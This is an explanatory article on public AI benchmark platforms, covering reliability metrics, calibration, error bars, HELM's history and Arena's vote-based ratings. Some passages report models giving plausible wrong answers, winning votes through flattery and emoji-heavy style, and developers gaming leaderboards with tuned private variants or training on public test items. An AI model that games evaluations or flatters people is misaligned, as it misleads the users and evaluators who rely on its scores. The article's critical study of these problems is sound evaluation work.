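# Public benchmark platforms for mapping where AI systems are reliable and where they fail

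## What a public benchmark platform measures, and what reliability means

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, or items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to many AI systems and compare the scores. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, with supporting software, carry out longer jobs. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface used as a reference point for measuring heights.

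A public benchmark platform runs shared tests on many systems and publishes the results for people who did not build them, usually as a leaderboard, a table that ranks systems by score. Companies read leaderboards when they choose a model, developers cite them when they release one, and under the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Someone who wants to give a system real work needs to know, beyond its rank, which tasks it gets right every time.

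### From items to a score

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) shows how many choices go into a single score. Its main items are 45 spreadsheets of the kind a junior auditor fills in, each accompanied by the files of an invented company. A harness is the software that gives the model each item and grades its answers. The model also needs a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and act as an agent. This scaffold provides one tool, a command line in an isolated workspace, and stops the model after 200 calls.

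Huang and colleagues ran ten of their eleven models at medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and one at high. Auditors wrote about ten checks per spreadsheet, and a spreadsheet passes only if it meets every check that applies. Code runs the checks where it can, and another language model judges the cells where several layouts would be acceptable. Each model attempted each item eight times, for a total of 3,960 runs. The leaderboard ranks the models by their average scores. Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 69.2%, and GPT-6 Astra is fifth with 43.6%.

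A different choice at any step would have changed the table. When models are scored by the share of checks passed, Claude Opus 5.5 gets 95.8% and the weakest of the eleven models still gets 86.0%. Reasoning effort matters even more. GPT-6 Astra goes from 23.6% at its lowest setting to 71.1% at its highest, which is above the leader's score at medium effort. The highest setting costs about six times as much per attempt as the lowest. A benchmark score therefore describes a model together with its settings, harness and grading rule.

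### What a shared platform adds

Developers do all of this in-house, but they can also choose which benchmarks to report and use settings that favor their own models, and outsiders often cannot tell. A shared platform tests competing models on the same items under the same rules, so differences in score are less likely to come from differences in procedure.

How a benchmark is run can matter a good deal. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) reran 14 benchmarks that HELM, a Stanford University benchmark project, had already run on three of the same models. On ten of the benchmarks, their results agreed fairly well with HELM's, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order). On the other four, which require free-form answers to match an expected text exactly, the correlation was only 0.25. HELM had shown the models worked examples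 first and Desai and colleagues had not, so the likely cause is that the models answered in the wrong format without them. A correlation based on three models is weak evidence, but this explanation is plausible.

A platform can also hide its test items from the companies whose models it tests. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a program that does this in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, outside experts contribute datasets, developers submit models, and NIST scores them on data that the developers never see. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Each platform also chooses its own rules, and a harness that suits one model may hurt another's performance.

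### Reliability and average accuracy

An AI system is reliable if it gives correct, consistent and well-calibrated results across repeated attempts and small changes to the task. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) start from the engineering definition, which requires evidence that a system performs its intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated conditions. They argue that average benchmark accuracy measures capability but does not show that a system is reliable in this sense. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, which draws on tests of 14 models, likewise calls accuracy "necessary but insufficient".

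The difficulty is that a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can bring a right answer now and a wrong one an hour later. Evaluators who repeat each item can report several figures:

- pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed, which is ordinary accuracy.
- pass@k is the share of items that the model solves at least once in k attempts.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the share of items that it solves in every one of k attempts.

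Programmers had long used pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, because a program can try many solutions and keep the one that passes its tests. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work where a system must succeed every time. If a model solves an item with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k for that item is 1 − (1 − p)^k and its pass^k is p^k. The benchmark score is the average over items.

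Imagine two models. The erratic model has a 97% chance of being right on each item, with independent errors. The steady model always solves the same 97 items out of 100 and never solves the other three.

| | pass@1 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic model | 97% | 88.5% | almost 100% |
| Steady model | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The erratic model's pass^4 is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.885. Its chance of failing four times in a row is below one in a million.

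A single run of 100 items would not distinguish the steady model from the erratic one, since each would get about three wrong. Over four runs, the steady model misses the same three items every time, while the erratic model misses about eleven different items once and hardly any twice. An evaluator can look for what the steady model's three failures have in common, such as dates in an unusual format, and warn users off such tasks. If the common feature is the real cause, the warning also applies to new items. With the erratic model, past failures don't help predict the next one, because every item carries the same 3% risk. Running each item three times and taking the majority answer raises the erratic model's accuracy to about 99.7%, but doesn't help the steady model, which repeats its mistakes.

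Real models fall somewhere between these two. In Huang and colleagues' audit, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same pass@1, 0.29 and 0.28. Over eight runs of the 45 items, Gemini solved 20 at least once and 8 every time, while Kimi solved 26 at least once but none every time. A firm that can check finished work cheaply might prefer Kimi. For a firm that can't, Gemini's eight items are more useful, if Gemini really is dependable on them. A model with a 90% chance of solving an item will still solve it eight times in a row 43% of the time, and Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn against reading a perfect record as a probability of one.

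They also set out how to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. With c successes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k for an item is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. Six successes in eight runs give 15/70, or 21%, for pass^4. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power instead gives 32%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average. The averaging over items has to come last, because raising the steady model's overall 97% to the fourth power would give 88.5%, which is a different model's figure. At large k, pass@k is nearly useless as a sign of reliability because it records only whether the model has any chance at all of solving each item, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows.

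Repeating an identical prompt is the mildest test of reliability. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) used a stricter test, giving models slightly altered versions of the same instruction and counting an item as solved only if every version succeeded. On instructions about the number of words, GPT-5 dropped from 96.0% on ordinary accuracy to 88.0% on the stricter count, and the smaller Qwen3-32B dropped from 83.1% to 40.0%. The gap between these 2025 models, which grew from 13 points to 48, matters more here than their exact scores.

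### Calibration and discrimination

A system that makes mistakes is still useful if it signals which answers are doubtful. Many systems can attach a confidence to an answer, and evaluators judge these confidences on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches how often the system is right. For example, about 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

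| System | Stated confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10 | 7 |
| B | 99% | 7 | 7 |
| B | 90% | 3 | 0 |
| C | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| C | 40% | 5 | 2 |

System A has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. System B has perfect discrimination, since every right answer carries a higher confidence than every wrong one, but it is poorly calibrated, with an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 70%. System C has perfect calibration and good discrimination.

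A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. System A scores 0.5, the level expected by chance. System B scores 1, and system C scores about 0.86.

The two properties matter in different ways when a user sets a confidence threshold and sends every answer below it to a person. No threshold helps with system A. A threshold of 95% works very well for system B, but the user has to learn that number from past results, because answers given with 90% confidence seem safe but are always wrong. With system C, the user can trust the stated confidence. Pan and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both properties. They also count abstention, which means declining to answer instead of guessing, as reliable behaviour when the system lacks support for a conclusion.

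### The margin of error

*Validity*, a textbook chapter on measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 items correctly, a score of 86%. The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in such a score, is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 500), or about 1.55 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 83.0% to 89.0%. If evaluators repeated the test many times, each time with 500 new items of the same kind, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the model's true success rate on such items.

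So the interval covers randomness in which items were chosen as well as randomness in the answers. Milletarì and Kundu separate the two. For M items with N runs each, the variance of the average score is (τ² + s²/N)/M, where τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities across items and s² is the average variance of a single run on an item. Adding runs shrinks only the s²/N term. In a simulation with 20 items and 20 runs of each, they found a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 answers as 400 separate items would have given 2.5 points, which is too small by a factor of nearly three.

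The relevant uncertainty depends on the claim. If the claim is only about how a model does on these 500 items, the steady model's score has no uncertainty, because it is the same each time. In a 2026 publication on statistical models for evaluation, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns a broader population of similar questions, as the trade publication ExecutiveGov explains.

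The interval assumes that the items are independent draws, so it is too narrow if fifty of them concern the same passage of text. It also leaves out errors that more data of the same kind would not fix, such as wrong answer keys, a harness that mangles some models' answers, or differences between the test and users' tasks.

Small gaps on leaderboards still deserve suspicion. A rival with 440 right answers leads by 2 points, but if the two results are independent, the 95% interval on that lead is about 4 points either way. Comparing the models item by item usually narrows the interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) criticised the lack of error bars on most question-and-answer tests. A re-analysis of a public comparison using *evalci* (2026), a software library that computes error bars, found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. Repeating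 a test can change a ranking more drastically. In *Beyond accuracy*, a study of twelve models used to automate medical assessment, several models that looked excellent on one run failed outright on another.

### Ability minus difficulty

An average treats a hard item and an easy one alike. Item response theory, a body of methods from educational testing, gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty on the same scale. In its simplest version the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

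P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

This is the logistic curve. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three, and falls to 12% when ability is two units lower. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so items near a model's level give the most information about its ability. Chess ratings use the same shape, with the opponent's strength in place of the item's difficulty.

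To fit the curve, a statistician makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, enters 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the table most probable. Adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. A model's ability and a new item's difficulty can then be used to predict how likely the model is to answer that item correctly. The erratic model fits the curve if every item's difficulty is about 3.5 units below the model's ability. The steady model fits only if 97 items are far below its ability and three are far above it.

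The curve's weak point is its assumption that a single ability level describes each model. One level can't describe a model that is strong in algebra and poor at reading charts. Desai and colleagues, who fitted this curve to their own data, caution that the assumption probably fails for some of their benchmarks.

### Contamination, saturation and construct validity

Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Stanford AIMS Lab gives an invented example in which a coding benchmark takes its items from a popular tutorial site, and the highest-scoring models are exactly those that were trained on the site. Their scores are stable from run to run and can have narrow confidence intervals, but they measure memorization. The usual defence is a private test set, which developers cannot train on because its items are withheld from the public. A model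 that does much better on the public items than on comparable private ones was probably trained on the public ones.

A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Desai and colleagues found saturation in their collection of 56 benchmarks. They compared the best model with the median model on each and dropped four benchmarks where the gap was too small to be meaningful.

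A benchmark can be free of both problems and still measure the wrong thing. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Desai and colleagues most closely study the example of BBQ, a test of social bias. One item describes a man and a woman who often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A biased model may pick the man, but so may an unbiased model that reasons badly. Across 53 models, the ranking by accuracy on BBQ was more similar to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. The average correlation was 0.15 higher with the reasoning tests (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

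Desai and colleagues acknowledge that this finding may have another explanation. A general ability may raise scores on nearly every benchmark, and they did not remove its effect before making the comparison. Bias may also be several different things, in which case bias tests would agree poorly with one another even if each were sound. The gym question still makes their interpretation plausible, and this matters in practice because companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new commercial model.

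### The uneven pattern of AI abilities

AI systems can often do hard tasks yet fail at easier ones that we would expect a person with the same skills to manage. Researchers call this pattern jagged. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, notes that leading systems answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science yet struggle to count objects in an image, reason about physical space or recover from basic errors in long tasks.

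Zhou, Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues published an influential early study in *Nature* in 2024. As Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher at the Open University of Catalonia, summarised it for Science Media Centre Spain, larger and more heavily trained language models did better on difficult tasks but became less reliable on simple ones. They also tended to give plausible wrong answers where they might have avoided the question. According to AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert was pessimistic about human oversight because people rely too much on the models and fail to recognise wrong answers, whatever the difficulty of the task. Those models are long out of date, and the trend may not hold for newer ones, but performance is still uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found errors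 among the best current models on questions that most people answer easily.

How uneven a model looks depends on whether questions are ranked by their difficulty for people or for models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) defines two rates using exam questions whose difficulty for students is known. The "savant rate" is the share of the hardest third of questions that over 90% of models solve, and the "brittleness rate" is the share of the easiest third that fewer than half of the models solve. Difficulty for models, estimated from their right and wrong answers, matched difficulty for students poorly. How hard a task feels to a user is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

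*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) formally models the economic cost of this. The gain from adopting a system depends on both its average quality and whether users can find where it is reliable. A system can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if a correct answer to one question does little to help users predict whether the next will be correct.

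## HELM: many tasks and many measures, with every output published

Finding a model's weak spots requires results on many kinds of tasks. Until late 2022, nobody had such results for the leading language models under the same conditions. Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) set out to produce them with Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM), first released in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT.

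Developers at the time each chose their own benchmarks. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, picked 16 core tests and found that the average model had results on only 17.9% of them, even counting later papers by other researchers. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no tests in common. Even when two models had results on the same test, the results were often not comparable. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model picks the likeliest ending for a passage, some developers had first trained their model on the task, while others had only shown it a few examples.

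The Stanford team ran 30 models from 12 organisations on the same tests with the same prompts, usually with five worked examples before each question. This raised the average share of the tests that each model had been run on from 17.9% to 96.0%. Technical problems prevented the remaining runs; for instance, five models did not supply the probabilities that some tests need. The evaluation took 17.4 million queries, about $38,000 of commercial model use and 19,500 hours on graphics chips. By February 2023 the team had tested 34 models, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Improving Transparency in AI Language Models* (2023).

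### The grid

HELM calls each test a scenario, which combines a task, a type of text and a language. Nine of the 16 core scenarios are question answering. The others cover search, summarization, sentiment analysis, detection of toxic comments and a mixed set of classification tasks. The team planned to apply seven measures to each core scenario, for 112 combinations, and completed 98. Most of the missing combinations make no sense. For example, a model that only picks A, B, C or D writes no text that could be toxic. Another 26 scenarios target particular skills and risks, such as reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted books.

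The table shows how to read one model's results on one scenario. Liang and colleagues give these numbers as an illustration for anatomy questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

| Measure | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of questions right | 0.571 |
| Calibration | Average gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) | 0.221 |
| Robustness | Share right under the worst of several harmless changes, such as typos | 0.551 |
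| Fairness | Share right under the worst of several changes of dialect, or of the race or gender of people mentioned | 0.524 |
| Bias | How unevenly the model's own text mentions or stereotypes social groups | none |
| Toxicity | Share of the model's texts that an automatic detector flags | none |
| Efficiency | Seconds per answer | 0.147 |

This model is right 57% of the time and loses only two points when the questions contain typos. Its confidence is off by 22 points on average, which is a bigger problem. That figure alone does not show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

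To compute calibration error, the team used the probability the model assigned to its answer, not a confidence stated in words. They sorted the answers by this probability into ten groups of equal size, found the gap in each group between the average probability and the share of right answers, and averaged the gaps. Imaginary systems A and B from the discussion of calibration above show how this works. System A gave every answer 70% confidence and was right 70% of the time, so its error is zero. System B was right on all seven answers at 99% and wrong on all three at 90%, so its error is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90, or 0.277.

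Calibration error does not reflect system B's perfect discrimination. HELM therefore also recorded accuracy on the 10% of answers a model was most confident in, and the average accuracy as that share grows from 0% to 100%. Both figures rise with better discrimination, even when the probabilities are wrong.

To test robustness, the team used software to add misspellings, change capitalization and make other mild edits that don't affect the correct answer. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers every version correctly. A model could do well on this test by ignoring the details of a question, so on two scenarios the team also used contrast sets, in which a small edit changes the correct answer.

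HELM measured calibration and robustness, which are part of reliability, but not consistency over repeated attempts at one prompt. The team ran everything three times, but with different worked examples each time. For multiple-choice questions, they also set the models to always choose the most probable word, which removes most of the chance variation that pass^k is meant to measure. They drew up a list of desirable qualities from the topics of AI conferences and classed "reliability" as one that an outsider cannot measure without knowing the wider system in which a model works.

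### Win rates and how they shift

HELM ranked models by win rate because accuracy on a quiz and word overlap in a summary are on different scales. A model's win rate on a scenario is the share of the other models it beats, and its average win rate over all scenarios determines its rank. In the first release, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its comparisons on accuracy.

A model's win rate depends on which other models are in the table. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tests, and B's developer then adds model C, a slightly weaker version of B.

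| Model | Score on tests 1–3 | Score on tests 4–5 | Win rate without C | Win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 70 | 70 | 40% | 70% |
| C | 69 | 69 | – | 20% |

B overtakes A, although neither has changed, because B beats C on every test while A beats C only on the first three. If the ranking used average scores, A would stay ahead, 72 to 70.

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) at IBM found in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that this happened on the real leaderboard. The top two models, one from OpenAI and one from Cohere, changed places depending on whether a weaker Cohere model was in the comparison. They expect such reversals to be common, since companies usually release several sizes of the same model. A developer could also exploit the effect by submitting many slightly worse copies of its own model.

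Perlitz and colleagues also questioned the choice of tests. They drew 16 scenarios at random from HELM's 16 a thousand times, allowing repeats within each draw, and concluded that a different but equally sensible set could easily have produced a different winner. The number of questions mattered much less, since a tenth of them gave nearly the same ranking. The resampling method assumes that the 16 scenarios are a sample from a larger pool of equally good ones. That would be wrong if HELM covered every important ability, but the Stanford team did not claim it did, and they included only one sentiment dataset because they lacked the engineering resources for more. The criticism therefore seems right about the top of the ranking, but the broad order of strong and weak models remained stable.

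HELM's maintainers introduced a smaller successor in *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), where they acknowledged that a win rate means nothing in isolation. They kept it because they thought averaging unlike measures was dubious too. Later HELM leaderboards for long documents and for Arabic rank models by average score.

### What the first release found

The models of 2022 are obsolete, so their scores are now of historical interest. More accurate models were generally also more robust, though Liang and colleagues thought this was partly because of how they had measured robustness. One large exception was TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, which had the third-highest accuracy on questions about stories, at 72.6%, but fell to 38.9% when the text contained small flaws. Meta's OPT was about equally accurate at spotting toxicity in comments that mention Black people (51.3%)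 and White people (50.8%), which is close to guessing. With small changes to the wording, its accuracy dropped to 8.8% and 24.3%, a gap between the two groups that did not appear in the ordinary scores.

The relationship between accuracy and calibration varied by task, even between two tests that both involve common sense. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, which asks about elementary science, but worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was above 0.85. Good calibration on one task was therefore poor evidence of good calibration on another.

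Prompt format also had a large effect on scores. OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when it rated each possible ending separately and 30.2% when the prompt listed all the endings together, as in a multiple-choice exam. On questions with a reference passage, one change of format lowered the score of BLOOM, an open model, from around 60% to 8.5%, though Anthropic's model scored 67.3% with the same format. Giving every model the same prompt therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison, a problem the team called "a fundamental challenge" for standard tests.

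### What the published outputs made possible

The team published every prompt and response along with the scores. A reader who doubts a score can look up the question and see whether the model was wrong or gave the right answer in the wrong format. On HELM Lite, for example, GPT-4 Turbo ranked below GPT-4 because it followed the format instructions less well. Some developers had reported higher scores than Liang and colleagues obtained on Lite, but the differences were hard to explain because those developers often had not published their prompts.

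Other researchers could also study the results without paying for new runs. Perlitz and colleagues worked from HELM's scores for 37 models. In June 2025, researchers at Stanford CRFM used right and wrong answers from 183 models on more than 78,000 questions to fit the curve described earlier, in which success depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. On data not used for fitting, the curve gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time. The researchers then published the difficulty estimates so evaluators can test a new model on the questions that reveal most about its ability.

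Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* takes its table of 81 models' answers to 100 dangerous requests from HELM's safety leaderboard. It labels the test saturated. Because the prompts are public, outsiders can also rerun the tests, as Desai and colleagues did.

A drawback of openness is that developers can train on public questions. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) investigated how far small models built to cheat could game HELM Lite. The original HELM team had little defence against such training, because they knew the training data of only a few models and could only flag contamination that developers had disclosed.

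Publishing outputs does not guarantee that anyone spots a mistake quickly, either. Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2025) launched the *HELM Arabic* leaderboard in December 2025 with a bug that left the passage out of some reading questions. They posted a correction about half a year later, in June 2026, and the scores changed only slightly. Anyone who opened those prompts should have been able to see that the passages were missing.

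### The later leaderboards

The original grid of tests and measures was expensive to run, and HELM Lite, released in December 2023, dropped much of what made it informative about reliability. The maintainers ran each test once instead of three times. They stopped measuring calibration because developers no longer gave outside users the probabilities from many newer models. They also dropped the altered questions, on the grounds that robustness had correlated with accuracy in 2022. That reason is weaker, since a user of TNLG v2 could not have predicted its 34-point fall from a correlation across models.

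In exchange, Lite added medicine, law and translation, and it still showed that no model was best at everything. GPT-4 led overall, but the much smaller Yi model was best on questions about stories.

More specialised leaderboards followed. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models on five benchmarks covering six risks, including fraud and harassment. HELM Capabilities compared models on general abilities, and in September 2025 HELM Long Context added documents of up to about 128,000 words. Stanford CRFM reported a rank correlation of 0.90 between the Capabilities and Long Context leaderboards, so they ranked models in much the same order. Scores on individual tasks were more informative. GPT-4.1 answered 97% of multiple-choice questions about novels correctly, but scored only 0.214 out of 1 when it had to find one of several near-identical requests in a long conversation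 and repeat the reply. The best model scored 0.256 on that task. With only 100 items per task, small differences between models mean little, but the gap between GPT-4.1's scores on the two tasks is too large to be due to chance.

HELM Arabic was a collaboration with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model came first overall and on six of the seven benchmarks. Mai and colleagues excluded models that always use extended reasoning and turned it off in the rest where they could, which meant testing some models below full strength. Outsiders can use the published responses to check the scoring, but not to find out how the excluded models would have done.

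### Maintenance mode

HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the maintainers will add no new features to the software and no new evaluations to the leaderboards. The code and existing leaderboards stay online, and volunteers will fix significant bugs when they have time. The maintainers still accept code that lets users test notable new models themselves, but they warn that parts of HELM may break as companies withdraw old models or change how outside software connects to them.

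The maintainers give little explanation beyond citing a "lack of bandwidth" for ending their support of research collaborations. They do not mention money. Demand had not obviously disappeared, since the project's front page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists ten papers that used the software, on subjects from medicine to audio.

A live leaderboard needs people to add models, repair connections and answer bug reports year after year, and cheaper testing does little to reduce that work. Computing costs were probably not the main obstacle. Testing OpenAI's text-davinci-002 in 2022 cost about $9,300, and OpenAI supplied the credits. Perlitz and colleagues later showed how to rank a new model with up to 200 times less computation, and the maintainers built that method into HELM.

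HELM's known sources of support were better suited to launching leaderboards than to maintaining them. Long Context was a joint project with the luxury-goods group LVMH, with money from Stanford's program for industrial partners, and model developers gave credits for HELM Lite. A new leaderboard gives sponsors visibility and researchers a publication, while routine repairs give them neither. Support from the companies under test also creates a conflict of interest, even if published outputs make favouritism easier to detect. Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, turned to commercial funding. To last without commercial funding, a public test would need a standing budget for maintainers, preferably from a funder with no model in the ranking.

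## Arena: ranking models by users' votes

Visitors to Arena's website type in whatever they like, two unnamed models answer, and the visitors vote for the better answer. HELM, by contrast, used questions that its maintainers chose and anyone could read. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later took the name LMArena, became a company in 2025, and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, according to Messenger Bot's *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026). By June 2026, it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes (Arena, 2026).

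### From a vote to a rating

In a comparison, which Arena calls a battle, a user enters a prompt, and the site sends it to two models it has picked and shows their answers side by side. The user can continue the conversation before voting for one answer or declaring a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the official ranking.

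Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the logistic curve described earlier, in a different unit. If A leads B by 100 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, and A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%.

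| Lead in points | Expected share of votes won |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Fitting the model means finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, B beats C in 64 of 100, and A never meets C. The best fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. A is then 200 points above C, so A should win about 76% of votes against C. Arena can therefore rank many models without matching every pair often.

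The prediction works only if a single number describes how much users like each model. If A and C then split 100 votes evenly, no set of ratings fits all three results. The best compromise puts A about 33 points above B and B about 33 above C. It predicts that A wins 55% of votes against B (the actual share was 64%) and 59% against C (the actual share was 50%). Something like this can happen if users bring different kinds of prompts and each model is good at different ones. Arena's separate rankings for dozens of categories help with this.

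Bradley-Terry ratings don't fully solve HELM's problem with win rates either. When every pair of models is compared equally often, the ratings put models in the same order as their total wins, so adding a weaker copy of one model could still lift the original above a rival. The effect is much smaller with human votes, because users who compare a model with a slightly worse copy prefer the copy almost half the time.

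Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before a model gets a rating. With 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength whose ratings are known, the 95% confidence interval is about 22 points either way, so a 10-point lead between two such models is very weak evidence that the leader is better.

### Length and style

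Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, bullet points and bold type, whether or not the content is better. *Does Style Matter?*, an August 2024 post by Arena's researchers, adjusted for this by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Fitting the extended formula estimates each feature's effect on votes along with the models' ratings. Length had by far the largest effect. With the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

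Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which would normally give it a lead of 70 points. But A usually writes longer answers, and it wins only half of the battles in which both answers are about the same length. The adjusted fit attributes A's advantage to length and gives the two models the same rating.

This correction can go too far, since a longer answer sometimes covers more of what the user needed. The formula also doesn't count flattery or heavy use of emojis, which gain a model votes too. The mix of voters also biases the rankings. Future AGI (2026), a company that sells evaluation software, describes the voters as mostly English-speaking and concentrated in the United States and Europe, and recommends the separate rankings by language to anyone who needs, say, Hindi or Arabic.

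### What a preference shows about correctness

Votes are good evidence about tone, clarity and whether an answer did what the user wanted. Someone who asks for a funny wedding toast can judge the result as well as anyone. Votes are also reasonable evidence about correctness where users can check it, for example by running code. They are weak evidence on factual questions, such as whether two medicines interact, because the person asking usually doesn't know the answer and votes for the reply that sounds more convincing.

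Ratings are also relative. If every model became wrong twice as often but users' preferences between them stayed the same, the ratings would not change. And since each user normally sees only one answer from each model to a given prompt, the votes can't show whether a model would give the same answer again. A high rating means that users tend to prefer a model's answers to those of other models, which is useful for choosing a writing assistant but much less useful for deciding whether to check its work.

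In July 2026, Arena launched a leaderboard that combines users' votes with factuality, which has a default weight of 25%. To measure factuality, its researchers labelled over 2 million claims from about 170,000 battles. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a claim as factual if verifiable information from credible internet sources shows it to be true. At launch, visitors had to switch on the factuality adjustment in a menu, so most people still saw the ranking based on preference.

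Arena expects that models which are not factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard" under this weighting. Whether that holds depends on how close the leaders are. If the weight applies directly to wins, a model that wins 70% of preference votes but only 40% of factuality comparisons gets a combined 62.5%, which still beats a model that wins 60% of both. The preference gaps among the top models are usually much smaller than the 10 points in this example, so Arena is probably right about first place, but the adjustment is less effective at keeping less factual models from outranking more factual ones further down the leaderboard.

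### Llama 4 and private testing

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena released more than 2,000 of its battles, which showed long, chatty answers full of emojis winning votes. The style adjustment only partly corrected for this, leaving the experimental model in fifth place, still far above the version that users could get.

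A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., April 2025) argued that the rules themselves favored large companies. The researchers came from Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and from several universities and institutes. They studied about 2 million battles and identified many private models by asking unnamed models on the site who had made them. Developers could test variants privately without publishing the results, then release whichever had done best. Meta had tested 27 this way before Llama 4.

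Some of this advantage is luck. If a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model and each gets 1,000 votes, the standard error of each rating is about 11 points, and the highest rating will on average be about 22 points above the true value. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Real variants also differ from one another, so a developer can pick one that voters actually prefer. That second gain remains however many new votes are cast, even if the chosen variant is no better at anything else.

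Singh and colleagues' other main complaint was that Arena shared its data unevenly. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. Arena had shown the large companies' models to users more often and removed fewer of them. Arena reweights votes so that showing one model more often need not bias its rating, but a company whose models appear more often still sees more of what users ask and which answers they like.

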